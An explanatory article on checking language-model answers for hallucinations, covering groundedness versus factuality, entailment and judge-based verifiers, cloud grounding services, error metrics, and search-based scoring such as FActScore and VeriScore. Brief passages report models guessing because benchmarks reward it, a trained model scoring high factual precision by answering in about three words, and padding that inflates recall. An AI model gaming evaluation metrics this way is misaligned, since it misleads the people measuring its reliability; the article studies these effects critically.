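# Checking AI answers for hallucinations with retrieved evidence and judge models: cost, delay and errors

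## What a hallucination check compares an answer with

Large language models sometimes write fluent statements that are false. Companies that provide these models to customers, doctors or lawyers therefore often use a second system, called a hallucination check, to examine the answers written by the first model, the generator. They use the result to block an answer, repair it or record the failure. A hallucination is a statement in the answer that is false, or that is not supported by the source it should be based on. A check built to catch one of these faults can miss the other completely.

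Some checks use a judge, which is a language model prompted to assess whether an answer is acceptable. Others use a small classifier trained only to score whether one text supports another. A verifier is any model, large or small, that gives such a score. Many checks first split the answer into claims, which are single statements that a verifier can test separately. A common objection to judges is that they have access only to text and not to the computation inside the generator, which might show signs of a guess. How much that matters depends a good deal on what the judge has to compare the answer with.

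### Why generators write false statements, and what retrieval changes

A generator learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this training leads to errors even if the text contains no mistakes. A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after this first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

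Later training cuts the rate, but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", which favors models that always guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) aims to reduce hallucinations by fetching passages from a document store and adding them to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on that text instead of on what the model learned in training. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions from a German guideline on oral cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. With the passages,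 the share of answers that an automated judge marked as containing hallucinations fell from 42% to 4%. The team trusted the judge over human experts for this comparison because the experts were not supposed to know which answers had used retrieval, but could tell 98.5% of the time. In another medical test, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, human raters marked the hallucinations, and supplying drug information cut the rate from 19.7% to 4.7% of 213 prescriptions. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs.

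Some hallucinations therefore remain even with retrieval, and on harder material there are many. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deliberately difficult multi-turn questions about law, medicine, research and coding. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model tested, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight legal RAG systems and found at least one bad claim in 8.3% to 48.3% of answers, depending on the system and the body of law. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, lists the usual causes: passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact, documents that conflict, and generators that miss text in the middle of a long input.

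### Supported by the source, or true

Groundedness means that the supplied source text supports everything in the answer. Factuality means that everything in the answer is true, whether or not the source supports it. An answer can have either property without the other.

Suppose a customer asks a store's support bot how long she has to return a pair of headphones, and the bot replies, "You can return them within 30 days." Whether that answer is a hallucination depends on the passage the bot received and the store's current policy. The last two columns of the table show the results of checks that make no mistakes of their own.

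| The answer is | Passage the bot received | Policy today | Check against the passage | Check against current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded and true | Returns page: 30 days | 30 days | Pass | Pass |
| Grounded and false | Last year's returns page: 30 days | 14 days | Pass | Flag |
| Ungrounded but true | Shipping fees only | 30 days | Flag | Pass |
| Ungrounded and false | Shipping fees only | 14 days | Flag | Flag |

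Even a perfect groundedness check passes the outdated answer, because the answer matches the retrieved passage, and the customer still misses her deadline. A check can catch this error only if it looks beyond that passage and finds the new returns page rather than another copy of the old one. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, makes the same distinction by measuring factuality against world knowledge at a stated time and source faithfulness (its term for groundedness) against the supplied or retrieved text.

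Grounded falsehoods follow directly from how companies instruct RAG systems. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a generator instructed to answer only from its context. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the generator declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer without any passages. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without retrieval and "Not enough information" with the passages. The generator was using the context in place of what it had learned in training, so when the researchers corrupted a passage, it had nothing else to draw on. An outdated policy page would have the same effect.

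Other setups produce many answers that are true but unsupported by the retrieved text. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist reviewed the answers of 25 models to 104 questions. On average, 37.4% of answers were correct even though the retrieved text was not relevant, and about 9% were wrong despite relevant text. The 37.4% probably overstates the share of answers that were true but unsupported. The radiologist counted a context as relevant only if nothing in it was incorrect or off topic, so some "irrelevant" contexts may have held the answer, and the questions were multiple choice, which allows lucky guesses. Even so, a strict groundedness check on a system like this would flag many correct answers. Whether those flags count as correct detections or false alarms depends on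 how the people who labeled the test data defined a hallucination.

A claim that the source does not mention is also different from one that it contradicts. If the bot promises 30 days, a passage that covers only shipping leaves the claim unsupported, while a passage that gives 14 days contradicts it. Das and colleagues count the two separately. For one system, which paired GPT-5 with a retriever called E5 and answered questions on the EU's data protection law, 5.6% of claims were hallucinated, meaning unsupported or contradicted, and 1.5% were contradicted. The split needs some caution because, for several other systems, they report more contradicted claims than hallucinated ones, which cannot happen if both counts come from the same labels.

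Fan and colleagues use "grounded" more broadly, to describe a statement supported by either the supplied documents or the generator's training data. A company can rarely check a statement against the training data, because it seldom has that data. Fan and colleagues instead required citations, then checked that each cited work exists and contains the claimed content.

### What a check can see

A judge model that receives only the answer can compare it only with what the judge learned in training. That may be enough to check the capital of France, but probably not one store's return window. If the judge or verifier also receives the source text, it can compare the answer with that text, and several cloud companies sell this comparison as a service. Both methods need only the output from the generator.

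Other checks use traces of how the generator produced the answer. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detection methods, sort methods by the access they need:

- Black-box methods use only text that the generator has written.
- Gray-box methods also use the probabilities that the generator assigned to tokens as it wrote.
- White-box methods use the generator's internals, above all its hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer while reading or writing text. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained on hidden states to tell good answers from bad ones.

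Checks that use repeated samples can fall under either of the first two headings. They put the same question to the generator several times and test whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, and anyone comparing them would suspect an error without knowing the real date. A method that only compares the wording or content of the samples is black-box. Semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly the generator's probability spreads over the groups, is gray-box in Li and colleagues' scheme.

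Token probabilities from the original answer take less computation to use because they require no further samples, but they are ambiguous. A generator may split its probability evenly between "30" and "thirty", which differ only in spelling, or between "30" and "14", which describe different policies, and the probabilities would be the same in both cases. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) presents a detector that uses the candidate tokens as well as their probabilities, and reports that the tokens' identities add predictive information.

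A company's choice among these methods depends mostly on where its generator runs. Commercial interfaces to language models commonly expose token probabilities but not internal states, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), so white-box methods are typically feasible only for a model that the company hosts itself. The labels vary between papers. Belikova and Rykov use only two categories and count token probabilities as white-box, so a "white-box" result may not involve hidden states.

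Samples and token probabilities measure how strongly the generator favored its answer. In the headphone example, they might flag the bot's answer when it had only the shipping page and had to guess a number, but they would flag a guess of 30 about as readily whether it was right or wrong. They would probably miss the outdated returns page, because a generator that copies "30 days" from a passage it was given will assign those words high probability and repeat them in every sample.

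### Where the check runs

Before release, a team can run the whole system on a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with ones that experts have approved. One example of such a set is the legal benchmark that Das and colleagues used, which has 317 expert-validated question-and-answer pairs. Nobody is waiting for the answers, so the check can be slow and people can review its verdicts. However, its coverage is limited because customers will ask questions that are not in the set and documents will change after the test.

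An inline check must finish before the user sees the answer, so it is the only kind that can stop a bad answer from reaching the user. If the check flags an answer, the system may withhold it, generate another, attach a warning or pass the conversation to an employee. The check delays every answer, including the good ones. Many chat products display text as it is generated. If the check needs the complete answer, these products must either wait to display it or retract text already on the screen.

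The third option is to check a sample of the logs afterwards. The store can then find out that its bot has been citing last year's returns page, though too late to help the customer with the headphones. The checker can also take minutes over each answer. Logs often contain only text, so a company that wants to use token probabilities later has to save them when the generator writes the answer, or run the text through the model again if it has the weights.

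### How to count a check's errors

Take 200 answers that human reviewers have labeled, 40 of them as hallucinated, and run a check over them. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reviewers: hallucinated | Reviewers: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Check passes | 10 | 144 | 154 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right (30 of 46, or 65%). Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags (30 of 40, or 75%). The false alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags (16 of 160, or 10%). Precision and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse. Here about a third of the flags are wrong, although the check flags only a tenth of good answers. The base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated, is 20% in this table. When errors are rarer, precision drops even if the check does not change.

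A check's reported precision also depends on which class a paper treats as the target. Li and colleagues treat hallucinated answers as the target, as in the table. If good answers were the target instead, the same check would have a precision of 94% (144 of 154).

Most checks give each answer a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Suppose that a more sensitive threshold makes this check flag 36 of the 40 hallucinated answers and 48 of the 160 good ones. Recall rises to 90%, the false alarm rate triples to 30%, and precision falls to 43%. To compare checks without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a check scores a random hallucinated answer as worse than a random good one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the hallucinated answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one hallucinated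 and one good answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A company can't work out from a high AUROC where to put the threshold or how many false alarms it will get there.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The raters may be two people, or a check and a person. In the table, the check and the reviewers agree on 174 of 200 answers, or 87%. But a check that flagged 23% of answers at random would agree with reviewers who mark 20% of them as hallucinated fairly often too: 0.23 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.80, about 66% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

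κ = (0.87 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.62

A check that never flagged anything would agree with the reviewers on 80% of these answers and have a kappa of zero. In the prescription study, the human raters reached a high kappa of 0.858 when they marked hallucinations in the plain model's output. Fan and colleagues report plain percentages instead. Their two annotators agreed on whether a source contained the claimed content for 92.5% of claims, and their judge matched the annotators' consensus for 87.9%. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, so they shouldn't be compared directly with a kappa.

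All of these measures also depend on whether they count claims or whole answers. The GPT-5 system with the E5 retriever hallucinated 5.6% of its claims on data protection law, but its answers averaged 9.5 claims each, and 36.2% of them contained at least one hallucinated claim.

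## Checking an answer against supplied documents

Most groundedness checks follow roughly the same steps. They split the answer into claims, match each claim to passages, score how well the passages support it, combine the scores and compare the result with a threshold. Then they block the answer, edit it or log the verdict.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose the store's support bot receives three passages, all up to date, along with a question about returning headphones:

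- Returns page: "You may return electronics within 30 days of delivery. Items must be in their original packaging."
- Shipping page: "We do not refund shipping charges."
- Refunds page: "We send your refund five business days after your return reaches us."

The bot replies: "You can return the headphones within 30 days, and we will refund the shipping charge. They must be in their original packaging. The refund takes about a week."

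The first sentence contains two promises, so the check splits the three sentences into four claims. It also replaces "they" with "the headphones", because a verifier that receives only the second sentence can't tell what "they" means. A language model or a set of fixed rules can do the splitting. Either should leave out text that makes no checkable claim. *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on scoring claim splitters, warns that counting examples and hypotheticals as claims can unfairly penalize the generator.

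Next, the verifier scores each claim against each passage. With a large document store, a search step would first pick a few likely passages for each claim. The scores here are invented.

| Claim | Returns page | Shipping page | Refunds page | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can return the headphones within 30 days | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| The store will refund the shipping charge | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
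| The headphones must be in their original packaging | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| The refund takes about a week | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Each claim's final score is its highest across the passages, since one supporting passage is enough. Two claims fail at a threshold of 0.5. The shipping claim is a real error, but the refund claim is a false alarm because it fairly paraphrases "five business days".

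The verdict on the whole answer depends on the rule for combining the four scores. Their average is 0.59, so the answer passes even though it contains a false promise. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark of detection methods, averages entailment scores this way. For a judge, it uses the share of claims that the judge accepts, which here is two out of four. *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from the monitoring software company Langfuse, recommends failing the answer if any claim fails. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives 0.33 because one low score reduces it much more than it reduces the average.

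Answer length affects both the average and the any-failure rule. If nine claims score 0.95 and one false claim scores 0.03, the average is still 0.86, which mostly hides the error. The any-failure rule can reject long answers that are correct. If the verifier wrongly fails 5% of correct claims, independently of each other, a correct answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of failing.

Finally, the system acts on the verdict. It can block the whole reply, which also withholds the two correct claims. Or it can delete only the failed claims, which leaves "You can return the headphones within 30 days. They must be in their original packaging." This removes the false promise but also a useful estimate of the refund time.

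Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged in RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. The repairs were deleting each claim that failed the check, replacing it with text from the source, and having a language model rewrite it. A judge built on Llama 3.1 found hallucinations in 91.4% of the original answers, 65.3% after deletion and 70.5% after rewriting. Deletion kept less of the text, though (64.3%, against 80.1% for rewriting). The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which the annotators had found nothing wrong. Replacement sometimes produced nonsense. In one restaurant review, for example, it substituted a complaint about the menu for a claim about the ambiance.

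A company that only wants to monitor its bot can log the verdict instead. Langfuse suggests first using ordinary code to run a free screen for numbers that are in the answer but not in the source, then sending any answers it flags to a judge. The screen raises false alarms on derived values and reformatted dates. It would also pass the headphone reply, because the only number in that reply, 30, is on the returns page. To catch errors the screen misses, Langfuse also sends the judge a sample of unflagged answers.

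### Three ways to score support

The scores in the table could come from an entailment model. One text entails another if someone who accepts the first should accept the second. Researchers train small models to label pairs of texts as "entailed", "contradicted" or "neither", and the probability a model assigns to "entailed" serves as the support score.

AlignScore is a widely used model of this kind. It splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, scores every sentence against every chunk, and averages the sentences' highest scores (*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, 2024).

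In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argued that such models struggle when a sentence contains several facts or when the evidence for one fact is spread over several sentences. They used GPT-4 to create harder training examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, and then a document containing all of these sentences. It also wrote versions of the document with one sentence missing. For example, one claim gives the Tijuana Stadium's capacity as 3,000, and the supporting document mentions a capacity of 1,500 and a renovation that doubled it. If the doubling is left out, the document still discusses the stadium's capacity but no longer supports the claim. Trained on about 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them synthetic, the best MiniCheck model came within a point of GPT-4 on the team's benchmark.

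These models usually score whole sentences, and splitting them further may not help. When Tang and colleagues split each sentence into its facts, typically two to four, GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) rose by 0.3 points and the best MiniCheck model's fell by 1.4. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) reports a large gain from splitting. An entailment model that scored each news summary as a whole caught 52% of the hallucinated ones. HallDetect, which uses the same model but splits the summary into claims, caught 96% to 100%, but precision fell from 83% to around 60%. HallDetect also divides the source differently, so splitting may not explain the whole gain. The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues started from sentences and Oukelmoun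 and colleagues from whole summaries. Checking sentence by sentence is probably enough for a verdict if the verifier's training included sentences with several facts. Smaller claims are still useful for showing a reviewer, or an editing step, which part is wrong.

HallDetect also scores contradiction. For each claim, it takes the highest probability that any passage supports the claim and subtracts the highest probability that any passage contradicts it. In the team's example, one claim in a summary of a news story is that Mayor Ortiz opposed a rail extension. The highest support probability is 0.18, but the sentence in which she promises shorter commutes contradicts the claim with a probability of 0.86, so the claim scores −0.68. A claim about underground parking, which the story never mentions, scores −0.15. HallDetect flags the entire answer if any claim scores zero or below, so it can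 flag an answer for adding something the documents don't mention as well as for contradicting them.

A word-level detector can check an answer without splitting it into claims. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a small model that takes the source, question and answer together and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. It marks neighboring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 as one span. In the headphone reply, a good detector would mark "refund the shipping charge" but not the first half of the sentence. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, which has 18,000 annotated answers. In one answer about quartiles, the annotators marked only the words "highest 75%", where the source gives the lowest 75% or the highest 25%. The original model was built for English, but *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports support for seven languages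 and adds Danish and Icelandic.

A detector trained on human labels can also learn the annotators' oversights. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth with a refined set of labels that adds 3,540 unsupported spans. About 39% of these are generalizations that go beyond the source, and 18% are inferences stated as fact. In one case, the source reports 100 sick people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. The answer has "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the original annotators missed the error.

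The third option is to prompt a judge model. The prompt can define support in ordinary language, so a team can change the definition without training a new model. In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier describe the judge that the monitoring company Datadog built. The judge has to list every disagreement between the answer and the source, quote both texts, and label the disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. If the quotes agree, the judge can relabel the item as an agreement. Ordinary code then computes the verdict from the list, and customers can choose to flag only contradictions. The prompt calls the source "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer" to make clear that the source is the authority.

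A simpler judge answers one question per claim: does the source support this, yes or no? A bare "yes" gives no way to tell a close call from an easy one, so many systems use the probabilities that the judge assigned to the two words:

support score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 on other tokens, the score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use a more general form that adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell each verdict, so "Yes" and "YES" count together.

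A score of 0.80 means an 80% chance that the source supports the claim only if the score is calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which about 80% of the judgments made with a confidence of 0.80 should be correct. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it measures only how much more likely the judge is to output one word than another.

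Mulakkayala and colleagues used this score, and their verifier gave 2,050 claims a support score below 0.10. If the score had been calibrated, more than 90% of those claims would have been unsupported, but the annotators had marked text in only 46% of them. Missing annotations like the ones described above might account for part of the gap. Even so, the score ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881. As Gulati and Wunder point out, only the order of the scores matters if a company always sends its worst-scoring 5% of answers to a reviewer. A company that wants to interpret a fixed threshold as a level of certainty also needs calibration.

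Scores also tend to bunch at the ends of the scale, so adjusting the threshold gives only coarse control over how many claims are flagged. In the same experiment, lowering it from 0.50 to 0.10 only cut the number of flagged claims from 2,584 to 2,050. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) similarly found that many models, when rating answers to science questions as true or false, gave almost everything a score near 1, whether or not the answer was correct. Asking the judge to state a probability in words may help. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried this on choices between two answers and found an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. The gain may not carry over to checking support, which is a different task.

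### The Google and Amazon services

Google and Amazon both sell groundedness checks that a company can use instead of building its own. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the service takes an answer and a set of reference texts, which Google calls facts, and returns a support score from 0 to 1 that loosely approximates the share of supported claims. It treats each sentence as one claim and gives no credit for partial support. In Google's example, the answer "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" scores 0.54. Kate Winslet was in the film, but Brad Pitt was not, so the second sentence gets no citation. The first sentence of the headphone reply would get none for the same reason. The service does not check sentences such as "Here is what I found".

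Google's citation threshold, 0.6 by default, sets the minimum confidence required to cite a reference text in support of a sentence. Raising it produces fewer but stronger citations. The developer still has to decide what support score is too low and what the chatbot should do when an answer scores that low.

Amazon's version is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for model inputs and outputs. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores. Grounding measures whether the source supports the response, and relevance measures whether the response addresses the question. If the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan and the user asks for Japan's, "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. The developer sets a minimum for each score, and a response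 fails if it falls below either one. Because an off-topic answer can be accurate, a developer who sees "blocked for hallucination" should check which score was low.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Overall support; support per sentence on request | Grounding and relevance |
| Threshold | 0.6 by default, for citations | From 0 to 0.99, for each score |
| Longest source | 200 texts of 10,000 characters each | 100,000 characters |
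| Longest answer | 4,096 tokens, counting words and periods | 5,000 characters |
| Below the threshold | No citation for the sentence | Block the response or only report it |

Amazon also offers the check in two tiers, which can score the same response differently. The Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation, and scores different wordings of the same meaning more consistently. "The refund takes about a week" would probably score higher on Standard. AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for uses that involve reasoning or conversation, and tells customers to retest their thresholds on their own data after changing tiers. Updating a guardrail without naming the tier resets it to Classic, so a customer can change tiers by accident.

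### Errors from splitting the answer

A verifier can wrongly reject or wrongly accept a claim that still contains two facts. Mulakkayala and colleagues' rule-based splitter did not split the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the date. The verifier scored the whole claim at 0.00, and deleting it removed the correct half along with the wrong one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a verifier accepts an unsplit claim because the evidence supports part of it. This error is worse for a customer, since the promise to refund shipping would pass because the evidence supports the 30-day window.

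Splitting too finely loses context. If the check had left "they" in the headphone reply, the verifier might have compared the packaging rule with a passage about some other product. Oukelmoun and colleagues name pronouns as the main bottleneck in HallDetect, because a pronoun without the noun it refers to can look like a contradiction. The usual remedy is to have a language model rewrite each claim to make sense on its own. *TriQua* (2026) tests whether this has worked. A judge looks for words in the claim that refer to something outside it, and fails the claim if the original text says what they refer to. The judge does not fail a claim for vagueness that was already in the original.

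In the *MiniCheck* experiments, GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the claims across seven datasets, but rewriting did not improve its average accuracy as a verifier, and most of the small models became slightly less accurate. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models could often guess what a pronoun meant because the passages they received were already about the right subject. The researchers still expect rewriting to matter when searching for passages, where a claim such as "They must be in their original packaging" does not identify its subject.

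An answer can match a document but leave out a condition that makes it wrong. Suppose the returns page added that customers cannot return headphones once they have opened the box. A verifier that compares "You can return the headphones within 30 days" only with the matching sentence would still pass it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, puts this failure in its own category, in which evidence supports a claim locally but a missing condition defeats it. Smaller claims make the problem worse if the verifier checks each one only against the sentence that resembles it most.

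### Errors from the supplied source

Even with the right claim and the right passage, people disagree about how much a reader may infer. One claim in the *MiniCheck* training data states that a woman married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the passage says only that the couple lived there after the wedding. The inference is reasonable, but the passage does not establish it. Three members of the team labeled 80 such claim-passage pairs, and many of their disagreements were of this sort. A strict check will flag these claims and a lenient one will pass them, and neither result is simply an error. Datadog's option to flag only contradictions would remove many of these false alarms, but it would also pass a bot's invented claim about a 30-day return window when the only source is a page about shipping.

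Taking the best score over passages can underrate an answer that depends on more than one passage. Suppose the returns page allows 30 days from delivery and the order record shows delivery on May 3. The reply "You can return them until June 2" is correct, but it may score low against both texts because neither supports it alone. Tang and colleagues say their method assumes that one document is enough for each supported claim, although a developer can join several documents into one. Amazon's service evaluates all the supplied sources together, which should help. Google Cloud advises customers to break large texts into smaller ones, which probably makes individual facts easier to find but combinations of facts harder to find.

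The verifier may also accept less text than the generator did. LettuceDetect's limit of 4,096 tokens covers the source, the question and the answer together. That is enough for RAGTruth, whose longest example has 2,632 tokens, but not for a long contract. If the verifier cuts off the page that contains the evidence, it will flag a claim that the generator copied correctly. Amazon's limit of 100,000 characters is much higher, but a company with more text than that still has to choose what to send, and it can leave out the evidence just as the original retrieval can.

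All of these checks assume the source is true, so a claim copied from last year's returns page passes. Biswas and Vernier state this assumption explicitly and treat verifying the source as a separate problem. If retrieval supplies both last year's page, which says 30 days, and the current one, which says 14, the result depends on how the check scores claims. A check that keeps only the best support score will pass either answer, because each matches one of the pages. HallDetect's score subtracts the strongest contradiction, so both claims would score near zero and it would probably flag either answer. This alerts someone to the conflict, but it also means that a customer who was correctly told 14 days gets a flagged answer.

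## Checking an answer against evidence the checker searches for

A groundedness check needs a source text, and many answers come without one. If someone asks a general chatbot for a short biography of a physicist, the chatbot may answer entirely from what it learned in training. To check that answer, a second system has to find its own evidence, usually with a search engine. In this section a hallucination is a false statement, but the check only measures whether the pages it finds support the answer, and those pages can be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

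### From an answer to a score

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of relativity. He once repaired a neighbor's radio in Princeton. His work is beautiful."

The check extracts the claims and drops the last sentence, which is an opinion. It also replaces "he" with "Albert Einstein", because each claim will become a search query. The check then runs the searches, reads the results and labels each claim. Many checks read only the titles and short excerpts (snippets) that the search engine displays.

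| Claim | What the results contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein was born in Ulm | A biography that names Ulm | Supported |
| Albert Einstein was born in 1879 | The same biography, with the year | Supported |
| Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of relativity | Pages that give his work on the photoelectric effect as the reason | Contradicted |
| Albert Einstein once repaired a neighbor's radio in Princeton | Nothing about a radio | Undecided |

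Many checks merge the last two labels into one, "unsupported". The usual score for the answer is its factual precision, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*:

factual precision = S / T

S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of claims checked. The Einstein answer scores 2/4, or 50%. If the check left out the undecided claim, the score would be 2/3, or 67%. Factual precision describes an answer and is different from the precision of a check.

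Factual precision rewards short answers. "Einstein was a physicist" scores 100%, while a detailed biography with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90%. The usual remedy is to count recall as well, by setting a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K at 20, the one-claim answer has a recall of 0.05 and an F1@K of about 0.10, and the biography scores 0.90. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained by five methods meant to improve factuality. One method, FAITH, produced a model that answered requests for biographies in about three words. Its factual precision of 0.37 was the highest of any model on this task, but its F1@K was only about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model. On more general requests, its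 precision was 0.10 if answers with no checkable claims scored zero and 0.78 if the team left them out.

Counting recall can make a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared. When Amatya and colleagues scored one set of biographies with values of K taken from different groups of models, F1@K ranged from 0.33 to 0.44.

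Padding also raises recall. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, one model in that comparison wrote that it had no information about him, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. Most of the statements about the temple were supported, so they raised the score. When the team removed irrelevant claims, the factual precision of the models that gave long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general requests. These drops are probably too large, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

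An answer can also score well on both measures yet leave out the main point. Min and colleagues cite a biography of Mary I of England that accurately describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she got back into it and became queen.

### From FActScore to searching agents

Min and colleagues first computed their score by hand. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71%. Two annotators labeled a tenth of the data independently and agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

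Because this was slow and expensive, the team also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true or false. With the best variant for each system, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one. These scores are averages, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, so a close match can hide errors on individual facts. For InstructGPT, random labels would have come within 8 points of the human score. ChatGPT judged individual facts better, but it gave worse averages in some cases because most of its errors were accepting unsupported facts.

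The team chose biographies because its method assumes that a source's support for a fact is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. They are reasonable when checking a date of birth against Wikipedia, but much less so when checking an explanation of why a war started.

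In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues released SAFE, which replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. SAFE can make up to 13 model and search calls to check a single fact, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). One call rewrites the fact so that it makes sense on its own, and another checks that it is relevant to the question. The model can then write up to five search queries, one after another, before it gives a verdict.

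Song and colleagues objected that the evidence for SAFE came only from FActScore's biographies, and that on other kinds of text it extracted claims no search could confirm or refute, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". It also split one statement into four overlapping claims, so the same fact could count several times: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that outside sources could confirm. It reads the neighboring sentences during extraction, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Human raters compared the two methods' claim lists and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and reads up to ten results. Three people who did the same labeling task all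 agreed on 82% of 50 claims.

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) changed the order of the steps by searching for evidence on each sentence of the answer before extracting any claims. A small trained model then read the whole answer with about 186 snippets and wrote out the claims and their labels in one pass. This replaced about 60 model and search calls per answer with one model call plus the searches. Its scores for whole answers correlated well with VeriScore's (0.80), but it gave the same label to only 66% of VeriScore's individual claims, gave a different label to 18% and missed 15%. The model had also learned from VeriScore's labels, including the incorrect ones.

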